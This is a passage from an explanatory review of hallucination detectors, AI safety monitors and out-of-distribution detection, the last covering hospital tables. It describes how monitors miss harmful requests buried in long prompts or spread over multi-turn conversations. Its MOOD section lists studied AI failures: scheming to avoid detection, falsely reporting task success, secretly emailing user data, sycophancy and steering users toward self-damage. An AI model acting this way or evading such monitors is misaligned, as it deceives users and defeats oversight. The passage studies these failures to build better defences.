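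A bank can check answers about its own fees more easily, because it can search a small set of documents that it keeps up to date. It could check every answer that mentions a fee and use a faster signal to choose which other answers to check. The faster signal alone would probably miss the £5 mistake in the example above.

### Who decides which answers are wrong?

To calculate an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. People rarely have time to check thousands of answers, so many experiments use an automatic grader. One common grader, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. Researchers often count an answer as wrong if the score is below 0.3. This penalises correct answers that add a few sentences of explanation.

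*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used as a grader, with human judgement on 200 answers. People agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both graders labelled as wrong 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

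The choice of grader can greatly change a detector's results. For Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L as the grader but 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, the same change of grader raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.769 to 0.832.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why some detectors benefit from a bad grader. If the grader's mistakes are random, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but don't systematically favour any detector. If the mistakes are related to the detector's score, they can make a useless detector look good.

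For example, suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks every long correct answer as wrong, the answers labelled correct are 50 short ones, and those labelled wrong are 100 long and 50 short ones. The detector's AUROC rises to (100 + 0.5 × 50)/150 = 0.83, because ties between short answers count as half. If the grader instead marked a random half of the correct answers as wrong, the expected AUROC would stay at 0.5.

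This happens in real experiments because many detectors' scores depend on answer length. For example, the probability of a whole answer is a product of numbers below 1, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders on four models and four datasets. Using an answer's length as the score did well with graders based on word overlap but came last with model graders. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the model graders agreed most closely with their labels.

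How well answer length predicts errors is less clear. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer, even with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The length of a single answer detected errors better than perplexity on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.64, but not on Llama. The difference from Santilli and colleagues' result may come from the prompts, since a model told to answer briefly has less room to give a long answer.

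Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade answers and to detect wrong ones, because a mistake it makes in both roles would count as a success. The classifier by Obeso and colleagues could have a milder version of this problem. Its training labels were produced in much the same way as the test labels, so it may have learned some of the labelling method's mistakes. Researchers also treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, while Li and colleagues leave it out of the test.

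### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that appears in every sample, and Farquhar and colleagues never intended it to. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

The results of Li and colleagues give some indication of how much this matters. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, so a model's errors on it are more likely to be consistent than its errors on trivia. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were:

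| Signal | Trivia (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 70.9 | 55.1 |
| Agreement between samples | 87.4 | 61.1 |
| Perplexity | 91.0 | 61.6 |
| Stated confidence | 82.6 | 71.3 |
| Activation classifier (SAPLMA) | 91.7 | 76.9 |

Every signal did worse on TruthfulQA, but the activation classifier remained the most accurate. This may be because its training examples include misconceptions labelled as wrong, whereas the sampling methods only measure whether the model contradicts itself. The comparison is indirect because nobody counted how many errors recurred across samples. The TruthfulQA test is also small. It had only 154 answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% confidence interval for SAPLMA was 68% to 82%.

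A more direct test scores each claim separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes one that uses 25 samples per prompt. Another model classifies each sample as supporting, contradicting or not addressing the claim, and the claim's score is the entropy over these three groups. If all 25 samples support a claim, its score is zero whether the claim is true or false.

### Does a detector still work on a different task?

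A classifier trained to predict a model's errors may fail when the task changes. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the model's final embedding, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy does not require this training.

Obeso and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than classifiers trained on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. Classifiers trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. The need for long training answers is inconvenient because short ones are much easier to label. A change of subject hurt performance less, as the table above shows for medical questions and mathematics problems, which were not in the training data.

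Training on the right task doesn't guarantee good results either. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA separately for each dataset, but on Llama 3.1 8B its AUROC was only 67% for news summaries, compared with 93% for requests to use tools.

A classifier built on one model can also check text from another, if the operator runs the text through the first model. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text from the classifier's own model. But all the classifiers did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a larger model gets facts right that the smaller one never learned, so the smaller one can't be used to identify them as true. This is a drawback for companies that want to use a small, cheap model to check a large one.

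## Can a monitor catch unsafe behaviour of a kind it was not trained on?

A language model can cause harm with an answer that contains no factual errors, for example by helping a user plan a fraud. To catch such answers, companies use guard models, which are classifiers trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Most guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models fine-tuned on labelled conversations. An activation classifier, or probe, takes less compute. It works like the probe for false names and dates described above but is trained on examples of unsafe text.

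Both kinds of monitor learn what counts as unsafe from labelled examples, and may miss a kind of harm that the examples leave out. A guard model trained on threats and insults, for example, may not flag an assistant that lies about having sent an email. The evidence from existing guard models is mixed. Young (2025) tested ten in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The most accurate one correctly labelled 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones, although the gap for another model was 6.5 points. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small guard model that did about as well on three of four risk topics whether or not its training data included them. Those topics came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the unsafe prompts were probably still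 similar in style to those in the training data.

### Long prompts and long conversations

A familiar kind of harm can also appear in an unfamiliar format. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe multiplies the internal vector xⱼ of each of the n tokens by a learned vector w and averages the results:

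f = (1/n) Σⱼ wᵀxⱼ

Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 40 tokens but −0.99 in a prompt of 10,000.

Among the long test prompts, the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code, and the attacks placed a harmful request before, after or within similar code. The table gives percentages.

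| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe with sliding window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

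An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but this helped little on long prompts. Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute. The sliding window worked nearly as well without any long training prompts. It averages ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. In the invented example, that average is 5 however long the prompt is. However, a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores highly, which raises the maximum. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

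Multi-turn attacks begin with harmless questions and become malicious over several messages. The training data included artificial conversations of this kind, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the misses. Another probe missed only 5.4% of these attacks, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that checked only the requests the probe was unsure about. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although this comparison was highly uncertain. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based partly on these findings. The improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

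### A benchmark with failures left out on purpose

Published guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers have usually trained them on a huge range of known ones. If researchers found a new kind, developers would probably add it to the training data for the next version. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by training their own monitors on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

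The restricted data include 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with chat assistants. One language model wrote answers with a specified degree of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful the answers actually were. Benchmark users may build a monitor only from the restricted data and a pretrained model.

MOOD then tests the monitor on seven kinds of failure that the training data leave out. In four of them, the prompts themselves are unlike the training prompts:

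- **Jailbreaks:** a user gets around the model's safety training with a specially written prompt.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant claims to have completed a task although the software tool it needed failed or didn't exist.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant secretly takes an extra action, such as emailing the user's data to someone else.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.

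In the other three, the prompts are like those in training and only the answers are new:

- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user lavishly instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards self-damaging behaviour.

Feng and colleagues checked whether these failures were absent from the training data by having a language model search samples of it. The model found matches in less than 3% of the labelled training conversations for every failure except controlling, which had matches in 7.8%. They attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the checking model. However, their guard model caught controlling more often than any other failure, so controlling may be less new to it than the others.

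The pretraining data probably included text about many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly from its later training.

### What does an out-of-distribution detector add?

Feng and colleagues tested four types of OOD detector alongside their guard model. The first is an ensemble of five guard models that uses the highest of their scores, in the hope that they disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The second measures the perplexity of the whole conversation under a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The third measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's embedding of the conversation and the centre of the safe training embeddings. The fourth prompts an instruction-following model to rate its certainty about whether the conversation is acceptable.

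To combine a guard model with a detector, they add the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, and set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. Neither step uses the held-out failures. In an invented example, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −2 and a Mahalanobis distance of 90 scores −2 + 0.1 × 90 = 7, which triggers an alert. If the distance were 60, the score would be 4 and the conversation would pass.

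The table gives recall, the percentage of unsafe conversations caught, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
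| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The paper's main result is an increase in recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already catches. On the held-out failures alone, recall is lower but rises slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%.

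The other two detectors helped less. The ensemble lowered the average to 37.1%, because the five guard models gave very similar scores. Adding the model's stated uncertainty raised it to 41.2%.

No combination caught more than 10% of the conversations with missing tools, hidden tool use or insecure code. Perplexity rises when an assistant flatters the user throughout its answer, but a few words that falsely report success barely change it, just as a wrong date barely changes the perplexity of a long answer. Mahalanobis distance depends on what information the guard model's embeddings preserve. In a larger guard model, the embeddings of familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and many unfamiliar ones fell near the same line. The image classifier that couldn't tell dogs from cats had a similar problem.

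The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. When the monitor could flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, adding both detectors raised average recall from 33.7% to 35.5%. When it could flag 2%, adding both raised recall from 44.1% to 50.2%, and adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 56.3%.

### Would a larger guard model or broader training work better?

Adding detectors to a small monitor can help as much as using a much larger guard model. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, a monitor of 1.5 billion parameters with both detectors caught 36.7% of unsafe conversations on average, while a guard model of 32 billion parameters caught 36.0% on its own.

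The Gemma 2 models don't show the same advantage. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, reached 34.8% recall with both detectors, while the largest, with 27 billion, reached 40.4% without either. Adding both detectors to the largest raised its recall only to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained the largest model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size.

For each failure, they also trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus the other six failures. Recall on the omitted failure averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding detectors to the original guard model. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming but reached only 1.9% for insecure code.

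Some of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, such as the two that involve tools. To account for this, Feng and colleagues trained separate guard models with one extra failure each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The single model with broader training did much better than this group only on scheming and hidden tool use. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse training data alone. The results suggest that collecting more kinds of failure is worthwhile before adding a detector, although the experiment didn't test broader training and a detector together.

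### False alarms on harmless conversations in Swahili

An OOD detector can't distinguish harmful unfamiliar conversations from safe ones, so it can raise false alarms. To measure these, MOOD includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, the guard model with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%.

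Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector cut its false alarm rate to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This repair takes little data, but someone has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Every other unfamiliar language or harmless use may require the same repair. Until then, the 1% false positive rate applies only to conversations like those in the training data.

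### Learning only from acceptable text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use no harmful training examples at all. Their monitor, T3, learns from about 40,000 acceptable texts and flags anything that differs too much from them. It works as follows:

1. Three existing embedding models each turn the new text into an embedding.
2. For each embedding model, T3 draws a neighbourhood around every acceptable text, just large enough to contain its k nearest acceptable neighbours. It measures whether the new text falls inside any of these neighbourhoods, and inside how many.
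3. T3 then draws a neighbourhood around the new text that reaches its k nearest neighbours among the other texts being tested. It measures whether this neighbourhood contains any acceptable texts, and what share of them.
4. These four measurements from three embedding models give 12 numbers. A statistical model fitted to the same numbers for acceptable texts scores how unusual the combination is.

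The table shows the percentage of safe texts wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. The T3 results are for the version with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the acceptable texts. The last column gives the best result from a guard model or commercial moderation service in the same tests.

| Harmful texts | T3 | Best guard model or service |
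|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3 | 66.5 |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 87.6 | 72.7 |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 87.6 | 73.8 |

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 cut false alarms on OffensEval 37-fold compared with the "best baseline", the guard model DuoGuard, which had a false-alarm rate of 75.2%. The reduction is about 26-fold compared with the moderation service Perspective API, which had the lowest rate apart from T3's. On Davidson, the reduction is about threefold.

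The results on offensive posts may also reflect where the texts came from more than whether they were harmful. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from separate collections of instructions and everyday requests. Even for WildGuardMix, which labels its own prompts as harmful or not, the safe half of the test came from the instruction collections. T3 could therefore do well on OffensEval by flagging every social media post, including polite ones. A better test would add harmless posts from the same source.

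The tests in other languages have the same weakness. T3 was trained on English text and detected toxic text in 14 languages with AUROCs of about 0.98, but the safe texts apparently came from the same English collections. A monitor that flagged all foreign-language text could score just as well, and the Mahalanobis detector in MOOD did almost exactly that with Swahili.

When safe and harmful texts both came from HH-RLHF, T3's AUROC was about 0.5, or chance. This isn't conclusive, because every other method also failed. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the supposedly safe answers contained a lot of toxic language and often differed from the harmful ones by only a few words. T3 did much better on 46 harmful requests disguised as study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, but these all came from one rewriting method, so they may share wording that makes them easy to recognise.

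Another concern is that T3's score for a text depends on which other texts are in the test. Without the measurements in step 3, T3 wrongly flagged roughly 20% to 35% of safe texts, compared with 1% to 2% for the full method. The test texts included many harmful ones from the same collection. A deployed monitor would see mostly safe texts with an occasional harmful one, so it might benefit less from those measurements.

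T3 is fast enough to check text while a model generates it. Checking about every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the time needed to answer 500 prompts and 6.0% to the time for 5,000. The model that generated the answers had only 125 million parameters. A larger model takes longer to generate each token, so T3 could add a smaller percentage, provided the processor has enough spare capacity to run both.

### How many alerts would be correct?

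Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe. A monitor with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate finds 45 of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flags about 10,000 safe ones, so about one alert in 220 is correct. The guard model alone, with 39% recall, would find 39 with about the same number of false alarms, so adding the detectors catches six more unsafe conversations.

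Unfamiliar but harmless conversations make this worse. If 1% of the safe conversations were in a language missing from the training data and the monitor flagged 98% of them, false alarms would nearly double, to about 19,700.

For half the alerts to be correct at 45% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0045%. The lowest rate Feng and colleagues tested was 0.5%, more than 100 times higher, and the detectors already added little at that rate.

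A second check can reduce the work for staff. If a language model reviewed the original 10,000 or so alerts and kept 90% of the unsafe conversations and 5% of the safe ones, staff would read about 540 conversations, 40 of them unsafe. The second check wouldn't recover the 55 unsafe conversations that the first monitor missed.

### Checking written rules

A monitor can also check a system's actions against written rules, which requires no examples of unsafe behaviour. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) recommends runtime verification, which includes this approach, for language models because their internal reasoning is too opaque to verify before release. In an example from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent that repairs computer systems may make a repair only if its record shows an approval within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. In a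 small scripted test, this monitor and a second one that checked outgoing reports together blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. The monitor can guarantee that the rule is followed only if every action passes through it and the evidence of approval is trustworthy. The model's own statement that someone approved the repair isn't enough.

Existing records of agents' actions often lack this evidence. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs against five general rules, such as requiring approval before a payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in banking. The records contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type.

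Rules can also cover a conversation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, which converts messages into true-or-false statements and checks rules about their order. If a learned classifier does the conversion, it may fail on unfamiliar wording just as a guard model does. Tool calls are easier to check because the record shows directly which tool the agent used. A rule against emailing a user's data without permission might catch some of the hidden tool use that the monitors in MOOD almost always missed, but a similar rule for flattery is hard to write.

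## Why do detectors built for images struggle on tables?

Simple rules catch many impossible values in a table because every value sits in a named column. But detectors that work well on images often do badly on tables, and some rank corrupted rows as more familiar than ordinary ones. This is partly because of the data and partly because of how neural networks respond to very large values.

### How a table differs from a picture

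Every input in an image is a brightness value on the same scale, whereas a hospital record mixes numbers, such as heart rate, with categories, such as type of admission. An engineer has to encode the categories as numbers, and the encoding affects the distances between records. If the codes are 1 for elective, 2 for urgent and 3 for emergency, an elective admission is twice as far from an emergency admission as from an urgent one. With a separate yes/no column for each type, all three are equally far apart.

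Units have a similar effect. A blood glucose difference of 20 milligrams per decilitre is only 1.1 millimoles per litre, so the unit determines how much weight glucose gets relative to temperature. Engineers usually rescale each column by its average and spread in the training data, which solves the problem for that data but not for later values recorded in another unit.

Records also have gaps, because staff take only the measurements they think a patient needs. Filling a gap with the column's average makes an incomplete record look more typical than it is. Leaving out incomplete records avoids this, but then the experiment doesn't test how a monitor would handle them.

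Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so an image network can learn a local pattern, such as an edge, and recognise it anywhere in the picture. The columns of a table have no natural order, so a detector has to learn the relationship between age and blood pressure separately from the one between age and glucose.

Finally, a column's meaning can differ between sites. Researchers often use two collections of intensive-care records: MIMIC, from one hospital in Boston, and eICU, from many hospitals across the United States. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* notes that they differ in patients, structure and coding conventions. One study matched MIMIC's "Diastolic blood pressure" with eICU's "Invasive BP Diastolic", a name that refers to a sensor inside an artery. If the MIMIC column also includes arm-cuff readings, the two columns don't measure quite the same thing.

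### Why can a network grow more confident far from its training data?

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In this invented example, a network predicts death or survival from one rescaled laboratory value x, using two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 2 − x)

The logit for death is h₁ and the logit for survival is h₂. At x = 1.5 both are 0.5, so the network gives each outcome a probability of 50%. Above x = 2, h₂ is always zero, and the probability of death is

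p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1)))

The network's confidence is 73% at x = 2, 98% at x = 5 and 99.99% at x = 10. If no training patient had a value above 3, its confidence is highest in a range where it had no training data.

The same thing happens in larger networks. A ReLU network consists of a finite number of linear pieces, so an input that keeps growing in one direction eventually stays within a single piece. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the rates are equal, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit and the top probability approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost any input that is scaled up indefinitely. The argument also holds when only one column grows, provided that column still affects the gap between the logits.

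Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum. Most columns in a table have no such limit.

The energy score also fails in the example, because it falls from −1.3 at x = 2 to −9.0 at x = 10, which makes the input look more familiar. Distance scores can still work, because the pair (h₁, h₂) moves from (1, 0) to (9, 0), far from any training patient.

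Researchers have proposed changes to the network itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit* (2020) replaces fixed weights with a distribution over weights, which keeps a two-class network's confidence below a limit less than 1 far from the training data. That limit may still be too high for a monitor. If confidence settles at 90%, the network is still more confident about a patient with an impossible value than about many ordinary patients. In *Know your limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) proved that common uncertainty estimates for ReLU classifiers can't reliably identify OOD inputs, because the classifiers' confidence extends into regions without data.

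### The first tests on hospital records

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran one of the first comparisons of OOD detectors on hospital records. Their models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. For each of 14 clinical variables, they calculated six statistics over seven parts of the record, which gave 588 columns. Most of the models predicted deaths with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85.

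They then tried three kinds of OOD data. When they multiplied one column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, most uncertainty scores did worse as the multiplier grew, and fell far below chance. An autoencoder, which compresses each row and flags those it reconstructs poorly, did not have this problem. A simpler density model and two kinds of neural network designed to express uncertainty also avoided it. However, one of those two networks predicted deaths with an AUROC of only about 0.6, so its uncertainty may just reflect poor training.

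For the second test, Ulmer and colleagues left groups of patients out of the training data by age, ethnicity, sex, type of admission or diagnosis. Only newborns were easy to detect. The other groups probably overlapped too much with the remaining patients, even where many columns had different averages. In the third test, which used MIMIC-III and eICU as OOD data for each other, the density models again did best.

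### Twenty-four detectors in intensive care

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, extended these tests to newer detectors. The journal version appeared in 2025. They used 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, and again predicted deaths in hospital. They compared seven density models and 17 post-hoc detectors, and applied each post-hoc detector to three networks:

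- **MLP:** a plain network of fully connected layers.
- **ResNet:** a similar network with shortcuts between layers.
- **FT-Transformer:** a network that uses attention to relate the columns to one another.

They trained all three from scratch, so the results don't cover tabular foundation models.

The far-OOD test treated one dataset as ID and the other as OOD, using only the columns they shared. The near-OOD tests split a single dataset by a patient characteristic. Depending on the test, the ID patients were Caucasian, over 70, or first admitted to the cardiovascular unit, and the remaining patients were OOD. The table gives AUROCs in percent for selected detectors.

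| Detector | eICU against MIMIC-IV | eICU by ethnicity | eICU by age | MIMIC-IV against eICU | MIMIC-IV by first unit | MIMIC-IV by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 99.8 | 79.4 | 56.8 |
| Normalizing flow | 100.0 | 61.1 | 49.7 | 87.4 | 31.8 | 51.6 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 96.9 | 58.4 | 51.6 | 99.7 | 74.0 | 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, ResNet | 91.2 | 59.2 | 50.1 | 93.0 | 57.7 | 54.3 |
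| MSP, MLP | 51.2 | 47.1 | 46.3 | 13.4 | 66.0 | 52.4 |
| Energy, MLP | 51.4 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 14.4 | 65.9 | 52.3 |
| MSP, FT-Transformer | 74.3 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 53.4 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the problem is almost solved for far-OOD data but still open for near-OOD data. The far-OOD conclusion deserves some caution because the two datasets differ in record-keeping as well as in patients. A detector may be picking up where a record came from rather than anything medically unusual, as happened with text from different sources.

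In the near-OOD tests on eICU, the autoencoder had to flag 94% of patients over 70 to catch 95% of the younger ones. When the patients were split by sex, every detector scored between 43% and 55% on both datasets. A hospital that knows its model was trained only on patients over 70 can flag younger ones with a simple rule on the age column. It needs a learned detector for groups that no recorded column identifies, and these results suggest that such a detector would often miss them.

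On the plain network, the MSP scored 13.4% with MIMIC-IV as ID data. The network was therefore more confident about the patient from the other dataset in about 87% of pairs. Distance-based detectors mostly avoided this, and Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet matched the best density models in the far-OOD test. The FT-Transformer predicted deaths most accurately, but Mahalanobis distance worked less well on it in that test, so a better classifier didn't guarantee better detection.

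HI-VAE, a density model designed for mixed column types, did surprisingly badly. It scored 56.7% and 68.8% in the far-OOD tests, while the ordinary version of the same model scored 95.8% and 99.8%.

### A unit error at the bedside

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also multiplied one column at a time by 10, 100 or 1,000 and averaged the results over 100 choices of column. These are the AUROCs on eICU, in percent. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a row with the density around its neighbours.

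| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 84.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| Autoencoder | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 74.4 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| MSP, MLP | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| MSP, ResNet | 49.4 | 35.1 | 16.8 |
| MSP, FT-Transformer | 50.9 | 55.8 | 71.3 |

As expected from the ReLU argument, the MSP on the first two networks makes a patient seem more familiar as the error grows. The FT-Transformer avoids this on average, but not completely. In a small two-column example, its confidence fell in some directions and rose in others.

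Errors of this size are realistic. One device may record the share of oxygen in a patient's air supply as 0.4 and another as 40, a factor of 100. A nurse who sees a heart rate of 800 will notice the mistake, but a model that reads the record automatically may use it to predict death or survival with near certainty. A monitor based on the MSP would not warn the doctor about such a confident prediction.

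A range rule catches the heart rate error, and hospitals should use one, but it can't catch every misplaced decimal point. A normal glucose level of 90 milligrams per decilitre might be recorded as 900, which is possible in a severe diabetic emergency. To catch that error, a monitor has to check whether the rest of the record fits such an emergency.

### Should a monitor flag patients for whom the model works well?

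In the near-OOD tests, a detector succeeds if it flags patients of another ethnicity or age. Whether a hospital wants these alerts depends on how well the model predicts for those patients. Ulmer and colleagues reported that death predictions for emergency admissions had an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74. Alerts would have been useful there, but the detectors were barely as good as random guessing at recognising these patients.

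They also found the opposite in MIMIC-III and eICU. Patients from the two datasets were almost completely separate when plotted by their measurements, yet death predictions remained accurate across both. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged every transferred patient for little benefit. *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* describes models trained on MIMIC-IV and run unchanged on eICU. Their AUROC changes ranged from a gain of 0.005 to a loss of 0.172, so knowing that the patients came from a different dataset was little help in predicting how much accuracy would fall.

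AUROC measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly, so a stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model is safe to use. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' data, 12.6% of MIMIC-IV patients died, compared with 6.8% of eICU patients. A model trained on the first group could rank patients in the second group well and still overstate their risk, which matters if doctors read the output as a probability of death.

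If the hospital can check the model's errors for an unfamiliar group, a patient's membership in that group therefore seems a poor reason to reject a prediction. Checking is easier here than for loans because the hospital usually knows within weeks whether a patient died there. Until then, it can still show the doctor the prediction, with an alert to look more closely.

Some evidence suggests that unusual rows are harder to predict. In *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*, Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025) used OOD scores to set rows aside from ordinary tables. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, a simple model trained on the remaining rows was right about 80% of the time on those rows and 27% on the ones set aside. But they chose the thresholds by hand and treated the drop in accuracy as confirmation of the split. With two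 classes, 27% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the rows set aside may have come mostly from the rarer class.

A hospital could also test many patients together, since a group's averages can differ even when no single patient stands out. But in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), false alarms rose as the batches grew, because a larger batch also reveals small errors in the density model. With 1,000 rows per batch, the most robust method flagged 35% of ordinary batches on one dataset, and another method flagged all of them.

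### What can a monitor use when the model is made of trees?

Tree ensembles have no embeddings, but each tree sorts a row into one of its end points, called leaves. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, use the list of leaves that a row reaches, one per tree, in place of an embedding:

1. Record the list for every training row that the model classifies correctly.
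2. Find the list and the predicted class for the new row.
3. Among the training rows of that class, find the list that differs in the fewest trees. That number of trees is the score.

If a loan applicant reaches leaves 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 in five trees, and the closest training applicant reached 3, 1, 4, 2 and 4, the score is 1 because the two differ in one tree. A high score means that the applicant's combination of leaves is unlike any in the training data. Many possible combinations never appear in training. On a housing dataset with 20,600 rows and eight columns, an ensemble of only eight small trees had 385,214 possible combinations.

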